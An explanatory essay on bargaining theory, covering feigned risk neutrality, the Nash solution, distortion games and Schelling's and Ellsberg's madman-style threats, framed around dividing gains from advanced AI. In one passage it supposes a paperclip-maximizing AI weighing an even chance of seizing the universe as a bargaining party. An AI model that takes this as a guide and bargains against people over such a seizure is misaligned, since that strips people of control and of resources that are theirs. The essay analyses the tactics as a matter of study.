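# Feigned Risk Neutrality and the Madman Strategy in Bargaining over Advanced AI

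## What is being divided, and what does willingness to gamble mean?

Feigned risk neutrality is a bargaining tactic in which a party that dislikes gambling pretends not to mind it, hoping the other side will concede more to keep it from walking away. The madman strategy is a related, better-known tactic in which a leader tries to seem unstable enough to carry out a threat that would ruin the leader too. Richard Nixon gave that strategy its popular name, the "Madman Theory", while looking for a way out of the Vietnam War, though nuclear strategists had worked out much of its logic about ten years earlier. Both tactics belong to bargaining theory, the branch of economics and political science concerned with how parties divide something when all of them would lose by not agreeing.

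Advanced AI may offer an unusually large prize to those who use such tactics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson identifies two races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the extreme outcome of such a race in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.) One side gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that it can take nearly all future resources, and the other side is left with almost nothing.

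The contenders could also agree on a share for each of them before anyone knows who would win, instead of letting a contest decide. Such an agreement is a settlement. Breakdown is whatever happens if they don't reach one, which might be a race, a war or nothing at all.

Breakdown usually wastes something, so it is puzzling that bargaining ever breaks down. The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* points out that whatever result a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that result at the start, without fighting. In his example, two states are bargaining over $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The argument assumes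 that there is a true probability of each side winning, that the parties can divide the stake into shares of any size, and that neither side has a taste for gambling.

### Utility and attitudes to risk

Utility is a number that represents how good a party considers an outcome. In the standard theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) opens with a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral party values a gamble at its average payoff, so it prefers this one to the $40. A risk-averse party values the gamble at less than $50 and may take the sure money. A risk-seeking party values it at more than $50 and would turn down a sure $50 for it. A party's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount it finds exactly as good as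 the gamble.

Attitudes to risk come from how utility grows. If each further unit is worth less than the last, going from 0 to 50 adds more utility than going from 50 to 100, so a certain 50 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 100. Risk aversion in this sense can be sensible rather than timid, as when a hungry person prefers one certain meal to a coin toss between two meals and none. As Fearon notes, attitudes to risk are always about some particular thing, so a government might gamble freely with money and hardly at all with territory.

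### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no source. Two contenders face a stake of 100. If they reach no settlement they contest it, each wins with probability one half, and the contest destroys 20. The winner gets the remaining 80 and the loser gets nothing. (Fearon's states each pay their $20 whether they win or lose. Taking the cost out of the prize keeps every outcome at zero or above, which the square root in the table requires.)

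| Party | Utility of x units | Expected utility of breakdown | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, risk-neutral | x | ½ × 80 = 40 | 40 |
| B, risk-averse | √x | ½ × √80 ≈ 4.47 | 4.47² ≈ 20 |
| C, risk-seeking | x² | ½ × 80² = 3,200 | √3,200 ≈ 57 |

If bargaining breaks down, all three parties face the same coin toss for 80. To be as well off without the toss, A needs 40, B needs only 20, and C needs about 57, more than half the stake.

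A and B both prefer any split that gives B between 20 and 60 to breakdown. After each has received its certainty equivalent, 40 units remain. Half of those come from not fighting. The other half exist only because B dislikes the gamble and values it at 20, although it pays B 40 on average. Two parties like C would need about 113 between them out of a stake of 100, so no settlement could satisfy both. Fearon sets such parties aside. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many states have had one, with Hitler as a possible exception.

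### When the stake grows a thousandfold

Some writers expect AI to make settlement easier because it would make the stake so much larger. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler assumed that total resources grow a thousandfold and that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold gain is worth the same. Suppose two contenders begin with equal holdings, and one considers trying to grab 90 per cent of the enlarged total instead of accepting half by agreement. If the grab fails, it is left with what it had at the start. On Drexler's assumptions (the calculation is an illustration, not his), if the total grows by only half, the grab is worth trying even at a 59 per cent chance of failure. If the total grows a thousandfold, any chance of failure above 8 per cent makes it a bad bet. Drexler's 2024 written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*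 notes a weakness in this argument. Under a logarithmic formula, doubling vast wealth is worth as much as doubling modest wealth, but most people care far more about the modest case. The argument therefore requires decision-makers to see the whole expansion as one step from where they stand today. If they saw it as a series of smaller steps, each would look more like growth by half, where the grab is more attractive. Drexler also grants that abundance does not settle questions of security. His 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", but a rival with vast resources might still use them to attack.

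Forethought gives an example in which two great powers each hold 10 units now. Each would control 10,000 with a decisive strategic advantage and drop to 1 if the other gained it first. With logarithmic utility and even odds, racing is worth the same to each power as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000, and any division that gives each side between about 1 and 99 per cent of the total is better for both than racing. This range narrows as one side becomes more likely to win. It covers 98 per cent of the total at even odds, about 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and about 9 per cent when it has a 99 per cent chance. These figures assume that both powers are risk-averse and that each knows this about the other.

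### Five poses

A pose is behaviour or talk meant to make others believe one has an attitude that one lacks. A contender that wants to look readier for breakdown than it is could pretend to be several different things, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. Roseanne McManus (2019) makes this complaint in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* about madness, which most earlier work either left vague or defined narrowly. The poses differ in what the other side would have to believe.

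To pose as risk-neutral, B must convince the other side that B values an even chance of 80 or nothing at 40. This claim about B's tastes is unremarkable, since insurers and large investors behave roughly that way over sums that are small to them. But tastes for risk affect which trades benefit a person. Forethought describes two people, Annie and Bob, who have an even chance of both ending up with 100 units or both ending up with 10. Annie is risk-neutral and values her prospect at 55. Bob has logarithmic utility and values his at about 31.6. Annie can therefore sell Bob insurance. He pays her 30 in the good case, she pays him 8 in the bad one, and each is better off by their own measure. Annie now holds either 130 or 2. A second Bob who had only pretended to be like Annie would value that position at about 16, half of what his original prospect was worth to him.

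A party that poses as insatiable makes a bigger claim, that it values each further unit as much as the last, however much it already has. Forethought's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. If it has an even chance of seizing the universe, it will accept no less than half the universe to give up that chance. Such a party is risk-neutral about gambles of every size. But a party can be nearly risk-neutral over small sums and very cautious over large ones. Forethought describes an AI whose utility levels off slowly as its wealth grows. It is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, but it would give up an even chance of practically unlimited wealth for a 51 per cent chance of about $4 million. A record of risk-neutral small bets is therefore weak evidence of how a party would treat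 a very large one. Wanting more is also weak evidence, since a party with logarithmic utility always wants more but is risk-averse.

Stubbornness describes how a party behaves and need not involve its attitude to gambles. In the worked example, a risk-neutral party refuses an offer of 30 because it expects 40 from breakdown. A stubborn B also refuses 30, although breakdown is worth only 20 to it. The other side has to believe that B will hold to its demand even when doing so makes B worse off. McManus cites a model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff with "irrationally tough" types, who reject low offers even when fighting is worse for them.

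A party can seem unpredictable without convincing anyone that it has a particular preference or demand. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist, described this pose in a 1959 lecture. As McManus recounts it, the victim comes to think that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The effect of this belief depends on how bad breakdown would be for the victim. If A expects a share of 60 from a settlement with B, a 1 per cent chance of ending up in the contest lowers A's expected payoff by about 0.2 units, which is hardly worth a concession. If breakdown would instead leave A 10,000 units worse off, the same chance lowers it by 100, as much as the entire stake.

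The madman pose applies where breakdown would ruin everyone. If the contest in the worked example destroyed all 100 units, breakdown would be worth nothing to A, B or C, and no appetite for risk would make it attractive. A threat to break off then works only if the other side believes that the threatener's own ruin will not stop it. McManus describes two beliefs that would be enough. One is that a leader weighs consequences rationally but has extreme preferences, such as near indifference to the costs of war or an unusual tolerance for risk. The other is that the leader does not weigh consequences at all. A madman of the first kind can be perfectly predictable, which is why Ellsberg too distinguished abnormal payoffs from unpredictability. Madness is harder to separate from stubbornness. A party that refuses to lower its demand when refusal means total ruin is still only being stubborn, but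 most onlookers would call it mad.

Feigned risk neutrality is the least dramatic of the five and perhaps the easiest to believe. B's true minimum in the worked example is 20, and the other side cannot observe it directly. Fearon includes hidden facts of this kind among his explanations of war, since states know their own willingness to fight better than their rivals do and can gain by exaggerating it. He also shows that merely claiming to be ready to fight achieves little, because if the other side gave more to anyone who made the claim, everyone would make it and it would carry no information. B would need to do something that a party with a minimum of 20 would lose something by imitating, or else face a credulous opponent.

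Suppose that B has one or the other but passes for A. Any split that gives B between 20 and 40 now appears unacceptable to B, so B can ask for 40 as though that were its minimum. The temptation to pretend grows with the stake. In Forethought's race between great powers, a risk-averse power would accept anything above 100 units. If it passed for risk-neutral, it could insist on an even split of about 5,000 as its minimum, which is fifty times its real one.

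## Does the contender who seems readier to gamble get the larger share?

In the worked example, A needs at least 40 of the 100 units and B needs at least 20, which leaves 40 to bargain over. These minimums limit the possible settlements but don't determine which one the parties reach. For a long time, economists doubted that theory could determine this at all. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that they attributed the outcome to "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it would depend on the bargainers' psychology. The mathematician John Nash broke with that view in 1950 with a theory in which the parties are fully rational and their attitudes to risk determine who gets what.

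### The Nash solution

Nash's rule, now known as the Nash solution, begins with each party's gain, meaning its utility from an agreement minus its utility from breakdown. The rule selects the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions, which Volij and Winter (2002) set out in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*:

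- No other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- If nothing distinguishes the parties, they get the same utility.
- Taking away options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.
- The outcome does not depend on the scale that measures each party's utility.

Because of the condition about scale, B gains nothing by claiming to want the stake ten times as badly. That would multiply all of B's utilities by ten, and the same division would still maximize the product. B can affect the division only through claims about how quickly further units lose their value to it, or about how bad breakdown would be.

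In the simplest case, breakdown gives both parties nothing. The stake is 100, A is risk-neutral, and B's utility is the square root of its share. Moving one unit from B to A increases the product of their utilities as long as it raises A's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers B's. A 1 per cent increase in A's share raises A's utility by 1 per cent, but a 1 per cent decrease in B's share lowers B's utility by only about half a per cent, because of the square root. The product is therefore largest when A has twice as much as B, or two thirds of the stake.

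In the running example, breakdown means a contest worth 40 to A and √20 (about 4.47) in utility to B. The arithmetic for A, B and C is illustrative and comes from no source. The table gives the product for several divisions.

| Division (A / B) | A's gain over breakdown | B's gain in utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 10 | 2.60 | 26.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 20 | 1.85 | 37.0 |
| 61.5 / 38.5 | 21.5 | 1.73 | 37.3 |
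| 65 / 35 | 25 | 1.44 | 36.1 |
| 70 / 30 | 30 | 1.01 | 30.2 |

To find the maximum, let s be the square root of B's share. A receives 100 − s², and the product is (60 − s²)(s − √20). Setting its derivative to zero gives 3s² − 2√20·s − 60 = 0, so s is about 6.20. B's share is s², or about 38.5, so A gets about 61.5.

Most of B's disadvantage comes from its fear of the contest, which lowers the minimum it will accept from 40 to 20. If B had this minimum but valued every unit of a settlement equally, the parties would split the 40 spare units evenly and B would get 40. B loses the other 1.5 units because each further unit is worth less to it than the last, so giving one up reduces its gain from settling by a smaller proportion.

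### How general is the result?

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. According to the summary by Kıbrıs (2002) in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, replacing one bargainer with another who ranks the sure outcomes in the same order but has a more concave utility function, one whose slope falls off faster, raises the opponent's utility. The theorem covers both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope for. In the case where breakdown gives both parties nothing, A would get 61.8 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 66.7 under Nash's. Other economists later extended the result to more than two parties.

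Volij and Winter find the theorem odd because two risk-averse people who divide a dollar under the Nash solution get fixed amounts, so neither bears any risk in the outcome, yet the amounts depend on their attitudes to risk. Roth's explanation was that the bargainers face "strategic risk". Neither knows what the other will do, so each sees some chance that the talks will fail. Volij and Winter object that the model doesn't include these chances. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, offers a model that does. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. Similar players split the stake evenly, and the more risk-averse player gets less when they differ. This seems the most natural reading of the theorem, because a party that is more afraid of breakdown will push less hard.

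Volij and Winter also show that the result depends on the theory of choice behind it. In the standard theory, one curve describes both how a party feels about gambles and how much it values further units. The economist Menahem Yaari separated the two in his "dual theory", where a risk-averse person values each further dollar as much as the last, but gives the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. For instance, a person who treated a chance of one half as one quarter would value an even chance of 80 at 20, as B does. Volij and Winter find that when both parties are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, changes in their risk aversion do not affect the Nash solution. When both like risk, the one who comes to like it more gets less, the opposite of the usual result.

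This finding helps B less than it might seem to. In Volij and Winter's model, parties who disagree get nothing, but in the running example disagreement leads to a gamble, and a party with Yaari's preferences would still accept 20 to avoid it. The Nash solution would give that party 40. It would get 50 if it passed for risk-neutral, so it too would gain from pretending.

The division also depends on what the parties stand to lose by not agreeing. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, which Binmore and colleagues survey, two parties take turns making offers and lose something with every delay, so the more patient one gets the larger share. If both value money in proportion to its amount, and one discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and the other at 10 per cent, the patient one gets about two thirds when the gaps between offers are very short. Roth counts this among the models in which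 risk aversion is a handicap. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, disagrees, because if a party becomes more risk-averse without changing how it ranks sure outcomes, its opponent's payoff in Rubinstein's model stays the same. A party in this kind of bargaining would do better to feign patience than risk neutrality.

Osborne's own model can reverse the usual result. Two parties make incompatible demands, production can't start until one of them gives in, and neither knows how risk-averse the other is. More risk-averse parties give in sooner. Even so, if the two sides come from separate populations, as buyers and sellers might, a party does worse when its possible opponents are more risk-averse. It does better if everyone comes from the same population and that population becomes more risk-averse. A party's payoff doesn't change when its population contains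 more people who are less risk-averse than it is, even though it can then more easily pass for one of them. When parties can choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse ones can even benefit from pretending to be more risk-averse.

### When the settlement is itself a gamble

All of these results concern agreements that give each party a definite amount. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are lotteries, some of which can leave a party worse off than if it had never agreed. The more risk-averse a party is, the better the terms it needs to accept that risk.

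Feigning risk neutrality could get a contender worse terms in a settlement over a new technology. Suppose two contenders agree to share whatever a project yields, and one of them has to give up a secure position to take part. If the project may yield nothing, the cautious contender has a reason to demand more, and the other has a reason to offer it. Both would then want to seem cautious. So whether feigning risk neutrality helps depends partly on whether breakdown or the agreement is riskier.

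*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports a laboratory test of a related idea. Pairs of players bargained over a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a sum whose size was random. The players who received the remainder carried all the risk, and they were able to negotiate better terms because of it.

### What happened in the laboratory

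These predictions are hard to test outside a laboratory because a negotiator's willingness to bear risk is not readily observable. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker therefore ran three experiments, reported in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (1985; journal version 1988). Roth's *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986) describes the design. Participants first made a series of risky choices, typically between $5 for sure and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. They differed significantly in risk aversion even over these small sums. The experimenters then paired the more risk-averse participants with the less risk-averse ones.

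Each pair bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. A player who obtained 60 per cent of the tickets had a 60 per cent chance of a large prize and otherwise received a small one. If the players failed to agree in time, each received a disagreement prize instead. Every pair played two games. In one, the disagreement prize was larger than the small prize, so a player who agreed could end up worse off than by refusing. In the other, it was smaller, so any agreement was better than none. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will do better in the game where agreement is risky than in the one where it is safe.

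The results supported this prediction, although Murnighan and colleagues describe the support as modest. A calculation suggests why a large effect was unlikely. Suppose that one player is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility, that the prizes are $16 and $4, and that the disagreement prize is, for illustration, $5 in one game and $3 in the other. Under the Nash solution, the risk-averse player gets about 52 per cent of the tickets in the first game and about 47 per cent in the second. A square-root curve is fairly close to a straight line between $4 and $16, so even a real difference in attitudes moves the division by only four or five points.

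Other influences had much larger effects. Roth describes an earlier experiment he ran with Murnighan, in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. Each player would either win their prize or get nothing, so attitudes to risk could not affect the bargaining. The theory predicted that the players would split the tickets evenly whatever they knew about each other's prizes. When the $5 player knew both prizes, many pairs did so, but many others settled near a split of 20 to 80 in that player's favor, which gives both players the same average winnings. Economists call such conspicuous agreements focal points. These two splits are 30 percentage points apart, and Roth judged the effects of risk aversion to be smaller than some of the focal-point effects.

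Attitudes to risk could still matter considerably in a bargain over a very large stake. Roth allows that the effect might grow with the prizes, and a square-root utility curve is far from straight over a range from nothing to great wealth. But a party that demands two thirds because it is readier to gamble would be asking its rival to ignore the most conspicuous division, an even split.

### Claiming to be less risk-averse

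The experimenters measured the participants' real attitudes to risk. Economists have also studied bargainers who can choose which attitude to declare, in what they call a distortion game. Each party declares a utility function, an arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the two declarations, and each party judges the result by its true utility function.

According to Kıbrıs, Yakar Kannai in 1977, and Crawford and Varian in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979), showed that each risk-averse party in such a game does best to declare the least concave utility function that fits its publicly known ranking of sure outcomes. This strategy is dominant, meaning that it is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If the parties are dividing a single good that both want more of, the least concave function is a straight line, so both claim to be risk-neutral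 and each gets half.

A short argument shows why this works for a single good when breakdown gives both parties nothing. Let the stake be 1 and let the first party declare a utility function u, with u(0) = 0. The second party declares v in the same way. At the Nash solution, the first party's share x satisfies

u′(x) / u(x) = v′(1 − x) / v(1 − x).

Each side of this equation is the proportion by which one more small unit would raise a party's declared utility, and the division balances when the two sides are equal. If the first party claims to be risk-averse, each unit is worth less to it than the one before, so the last unit is worth no more than the average unit so far. Then u′(x) is at most u(x)/x, and the left-hand side is at most 1/x. If the party claims to be risk-neutral, the left-hand side is exactly 1/x, the highest value it can have.

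As x grows, the left-hand side falls and the right-hand side rises, so if the first party raises the left-hand side for every x, the two sides meet at a larger x. This holds whatever v the second party declares, so a straight line is always the best declaration. When both parties declare one, the condition becomes 1/x = 1/(1 − x), so x is one half.

In the running example, feigning risk neutrality gives B a claimed minimum of 40, the same as A's, so the Nash solution divides the stake evenly. B's share rises from 38.5 to 50, and A's falls by the same amount. If the arbitrator accepts only risk-averse or risk-neutral claims, A cannot respond by exaggerating too, because its true attitude is already the boldest one allowed. Gómez (2003) notes this asymmetry in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. The closer a party is to risk neutrality, the less room it has to exaggerate, so a game of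 this kind favours the more risk-averse party. Two equally risk-averse parties would get equal shares whether they both declared honestly or both feigned risk neutrality, so neither would gain.

Feigning risk neutrality also gives B some protection. Under the Nash solution, each party gets at least half of the utility it declares for the whole stake. For a party that declares linear utility and gets nothing from breakdown, that means at least half of the stake. An honest B would have reached half of its utility with only 25 units.

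### Several goods

When a settlement covers several goods, the parties can misstate how much they value one good relative to another as well as how they feel about gambles. No strategy is then best against every opponent. Suppose, though, that each party starts with half of every good and the two trade at market prices until neither wants to trade further. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that any division they could reach this way under their true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game, which means that neither party could do better by changing its declaration alone. The result holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. Kıbrıs adds a converse for two parties. If both declare straight-line utilities and neither wants to change its declaration, the outcome must be one of these market divisions.

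Suppose two states divide 100 units of land and 100 units of oil. One values a unit of land at 2 and a unit of oil at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Each starts with 50 units of both, which it values at 150. At equal prices, they trade until one state holds all the land and the other all the oil, and each values its holdings at 200. Lying about tastes has not destroyed the gains from trade in this case. Attitudes to risk don't affect the result either, so a party that truly dislikes gambling does as well as one that doesn't mind it.

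Kıbrıs warns that parties who misstate their preferences can also end up with a division that leaves both worse off than another division would have.

### Claims that go beyond risk neutrality

The result that both parties claim risk neutrality depends on assuming that nobody can claim to like risk. That assumption makes sense if an arbitrator sets the rules, or if everyone knows the parties are cautious. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie about its utility would stop at claiming risk neutrality, particularly when there is no arbitrator.

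If A and B both pose as C, the risk-seeking party of the worked example, each claims to need about 57 units, and no division satisfies both. The contest that follows is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, whereas honest bargaining would have given them 61.5 and 38.5. If A poses as C but B claims only to be risk-neutral, A claims to need about 57 units and B claims to need 40, which leaves about 3 units to bargain over.

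Two parties who really did like risk could still reach an agreement. Volij and Winter note that under the Nash solution they toss a coin for the whole stake. Both would prefer this to a contest, since it destroys nothing. The toss would be a poor outcome for A and B, who are only pretending to like risk, because A would value it at 50 and B at only 25.

In Gómez's version of the distortion game, the parties toss this coin whenever their claims are too bold to be compatible. He finds that no single claim is best any longer. Many pairs of claims are equilibria, and any division that both parties truly prefer to the coin toss can result. In his example, honest claims would give the more risk-averse party a third of the stake. If only cautious or risk-neutral claims are allowed, the parties split the stake evenly. If any claim is allowed, the more risk-averse party can get anything from a quarter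 to a half, because it values the coin toss at a quarter of the stake and its opponent values it at a half.

The shares then depend on who commits first. If A can commit to a bold claim before B makes one, B's best reply is a compatible claim, as long as B gets more than a quarter of the stake. A can therefore take nearly three quarters. If B commits first, it can get no more than half, because A would rather toss the coin than accept less than half. A party that really is readier to gamble thus regains some of the advantage it had lost to feigned risk neutrality.

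### Does anyone believe the claim?

An arbitrator in a distortion game accepts each declaration as true, but a rival has no reason to. Binmore and colleagues point out that a bargainer can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless its maker would benefit from carrying it out. B would benefit from refusing an offer of 30 and going to the contest if it were truly risk-neutral, but not if it were pretending. A cannot tell which is true from what B says, because B would say the same thing either way.

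The same difficulty underlies one of Fearon's explanations of war. He argues that ignorance alone could not cause a war, because rivals who both want to avoid one could tell each other how strong and determined they are. But each has a reason to exaggerate, which prevents this.

In the running example, suppose that A can make one final offer and does not know whether B is truly risk-neutral. Either kind of B would accept 40, leaving A with 60. If A offers just over 20, a B that is pretending accepts, leaving A with nearly 80. A truly risk-neutral B refuses, and the contest that follows is worth 40 to A. The low offer is therefore better for A whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be pretending. If A puts that chance at 60 per cent, it expects about 64 from the low offer and makes it. If B is in fact risk-neutral, the contest takes place although both would have preferred a settlement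 at 45. If B is pretending, it gets just over 20, far less than the 38.5 that honest bargaining would have given it under the Nash solution.

Suspicion seems to have had a similar effect in the laboratory. In the experiment with prizes of $20 and $5, Roth reports that pairs failed to agree most often when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player knew only their own, but the $5 player did not know this. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was a ploy. A third of these pairs reached no agreement. Across the arrangements in which players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they reached one less often and on average earned no more.

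A rival who doubts B's claim can look at B's past choices. Murnighan and colleagues inferred participants' attitudes to risk from a set of choices, and the same method works on anyone with a record of taking or refusing gambles. Take a choice between $5 for sure and a lottery that pays $16 with a chance of 10 per cent and $4 otherwise. The lottery pays $5.20 on average, so a risk-neutral party chooses it. A party with square-root utility chooses it only if the chance of winning $16 is at least about 12 per cent. If B has refused gambles like this one, its claim to be risk-neutral looks false, at least for sums of that size. The evidence is stronger if B made these choices before it had any reason to feign risk neutrality, for example when it bought insurance years earlier.

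Gambles that B has accepted are weaker evidence, because B would lose little by taking small ones for show. If B took the lottery instead of the $5, it would lose the equivalent of only 16 cents. The bet would have to be much larger to convince a careful rival. If B turned down a sure 35 units for an even chance of 80, which it values at 20, it would lose 15 units, more than the 11.5 it could gain by feigning risk neutrality.

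## Why might a threat be stronger if the one making it seems irrational?

Taking a large gamble can support a claim to be risk-neutral, but it can't support a threat to cause a breakdown that would ruin everyone. A party making that threat has to convince the other side that it would act against its own interests.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished threats that people would want to carry out from threats that they wouldn't. A company that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does would want to do so anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents, or a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way, would have no reason to follow through. Making such a threat helps only if it works and doesn't have to be carried out, so a victim who sees this can ignore it. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness. Tyler Cowen,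 a former student of Schelling's quoted by History News Network, asks why a country would retaliate once it had been wiped out.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one driver.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Keep going | 1 | −100 |

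In a game of chicken, a driver who is sure that the other will keep going should swerve. Each driver therefore wants to convince the other that he will keep going, but the other has reason to doubt it, because both would lose far more from a crash than from swerving.

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965) how a skilful player might win a game of chicken. He gets into the car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window and wears glasses so dark that he obviously can't see much. Once the car is going fast, he throws out the steering wheel. The whisky and glasses make his judgement look bad, while throwing out the wheel makes his judgement irrelevant. Most of Schelling's arguments are about the second kind of tactic, in which a player gives up the ability to back down.

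### Schelling's ways of making the threat believable

**Removing one's own options.** Schelling's simplest example is a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher proves nothing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can respond by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The commitment therefore holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

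In Schelling's account, the buyer has left the seller with the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident, an idea he borrows from law. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) applies similar reasoning to the American troops in West Berlin. A Soviet attack there would have had to harm Americans, which made an American response more likely.

A threatener can delegate the decision to someone whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the other costs. A motorist may not think it worth suing over a minor accident, but an insurance company may sue to protect its reputation in later cases. An American negotiator whose position is fixed by law can't give way if Congress won't meet again in time to change the law. Union officials who persuade their members that $2 an hour is easily affordable may lose their own jobs if they accept $1.60.

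**Cutting off communication.** A threatener who can't hear pleas or counter-threats can't respond to them. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a collection of passages from his best-known book, includes the case of a parachutist whose radio can send but not receive. He can announce where he is and wait there, so his partner has to walk to him. The collection also includes Schelling's remark that a firm that hires a debt collector no longer has to listen to its debtors. Potential victims can make themselves unreachable too, but only before the threatener has committed himself, because disappearing afterward just ensures that both of them lose.

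**Leaving something to chance.** All of these commitments aim to make disaster certain if the victim refuses. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), Schelling also considers a threat whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may capsize whether or not anyone wants it to. The victim only needs to believe that the rocking is dangerous, not that the threatener would choose to drown.

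Governments do something similar when they move forces or put them on alert in a crisis. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that much of the danger comes from the people in charge, who differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions. If so, the same alert can be a stronger threat when an excitable leader orders it, even if that leader isn't mad.

### How much madness is enough?

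Daniel Ellsberg worked out how strongly the victim must believe the threat. His 1959 Boston lectures on "The Art of Coercion" included talks on blackmail and on the political uses of madness, according to his website's *Decision Theory* page. The research organisation RAND reprinted the blackmail talk, given on 10 March, as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In it, the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts this or punishes it. The threatener can make the threat believable by binding himself irrevocably, by putting up a forfeit (as the house buyer does), by making the victim unsure what would be rational, or by appearing irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, may really be irrational. The lecture on madness also covered Hitler's use of perceived irrationality, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory"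 in War*.

Let D be the victim's payoff from defying the threat without punishment, C the payoff from complying, and P the payoff from being punished. If the victim thinks the threatener will punish defiance with probability p, then defying is worth (1 − p)D + pP on average. Complying is worth C. The victim does better to comply when

p > (D − C) / (D − P).

The right-hand side is the critical risk. Its numerator is how much the victim loses by giving in, and its denominator is how much a defiant victim loses if the threatener carries out the threat.

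Suppose again that A is risk-neutral and expects 60 units from a settlement with B, and that B threatens to break off unless A gives up some of them. The table uses illustrative numbers to show A's critical risk for two sizes of demand and three kinds of breakdown.

| If B carries out the threat | P | Critical risk if B demands 10 units | Critical risk if B demands 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest of the running example | 40 | 50% | None: A prefers the contest |
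| The whole stake is destroyed | 0 | 17% | 50% |
| A also loses 10,000 units of its own | −10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If breakdown leads to the contest, B has to convince A that there is at least a 50 per cent chance it will follow through, even for a small demand. If breakdown is a catastrophe, one chance in a thousand is enough for the same demand. If A believes that there is one chance in 200 that B is mad, and that a mad B would carry out the threat half the time, then p, the probability that B follows through, is 0.25 per cent. That is enough for the smaller demand and almost enough for the larger one. B therefore doesn't have to convince A that it is mad, only that there is a small chance it is.

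The calculation also shows why a victim might want to seem risk-neutral. For a victim with square-root utility, the critical risk in the second row of the table is about 9 per cent for a demand of 10 units, roughly half of A's. A cautious victim who passes for A therefore seems harder to frighten.

The threatener's own payoffs don't appear in the formula. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly lists the victim having a lot to lose and little to gain from holding out among the conditions that favour extortion, but it also lists a threat that hurts the victim much more than the threatener. Schelling denies that this second condition is necessary, because a threat to smash an old car with a new one may work if the other driver believes it. *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, gives the example of pedestrians who stop trucks by walking in front of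 them. The harm to the threatener matters indirectly because it makes the threat harder to believe, though less so if the threatener seems mad.

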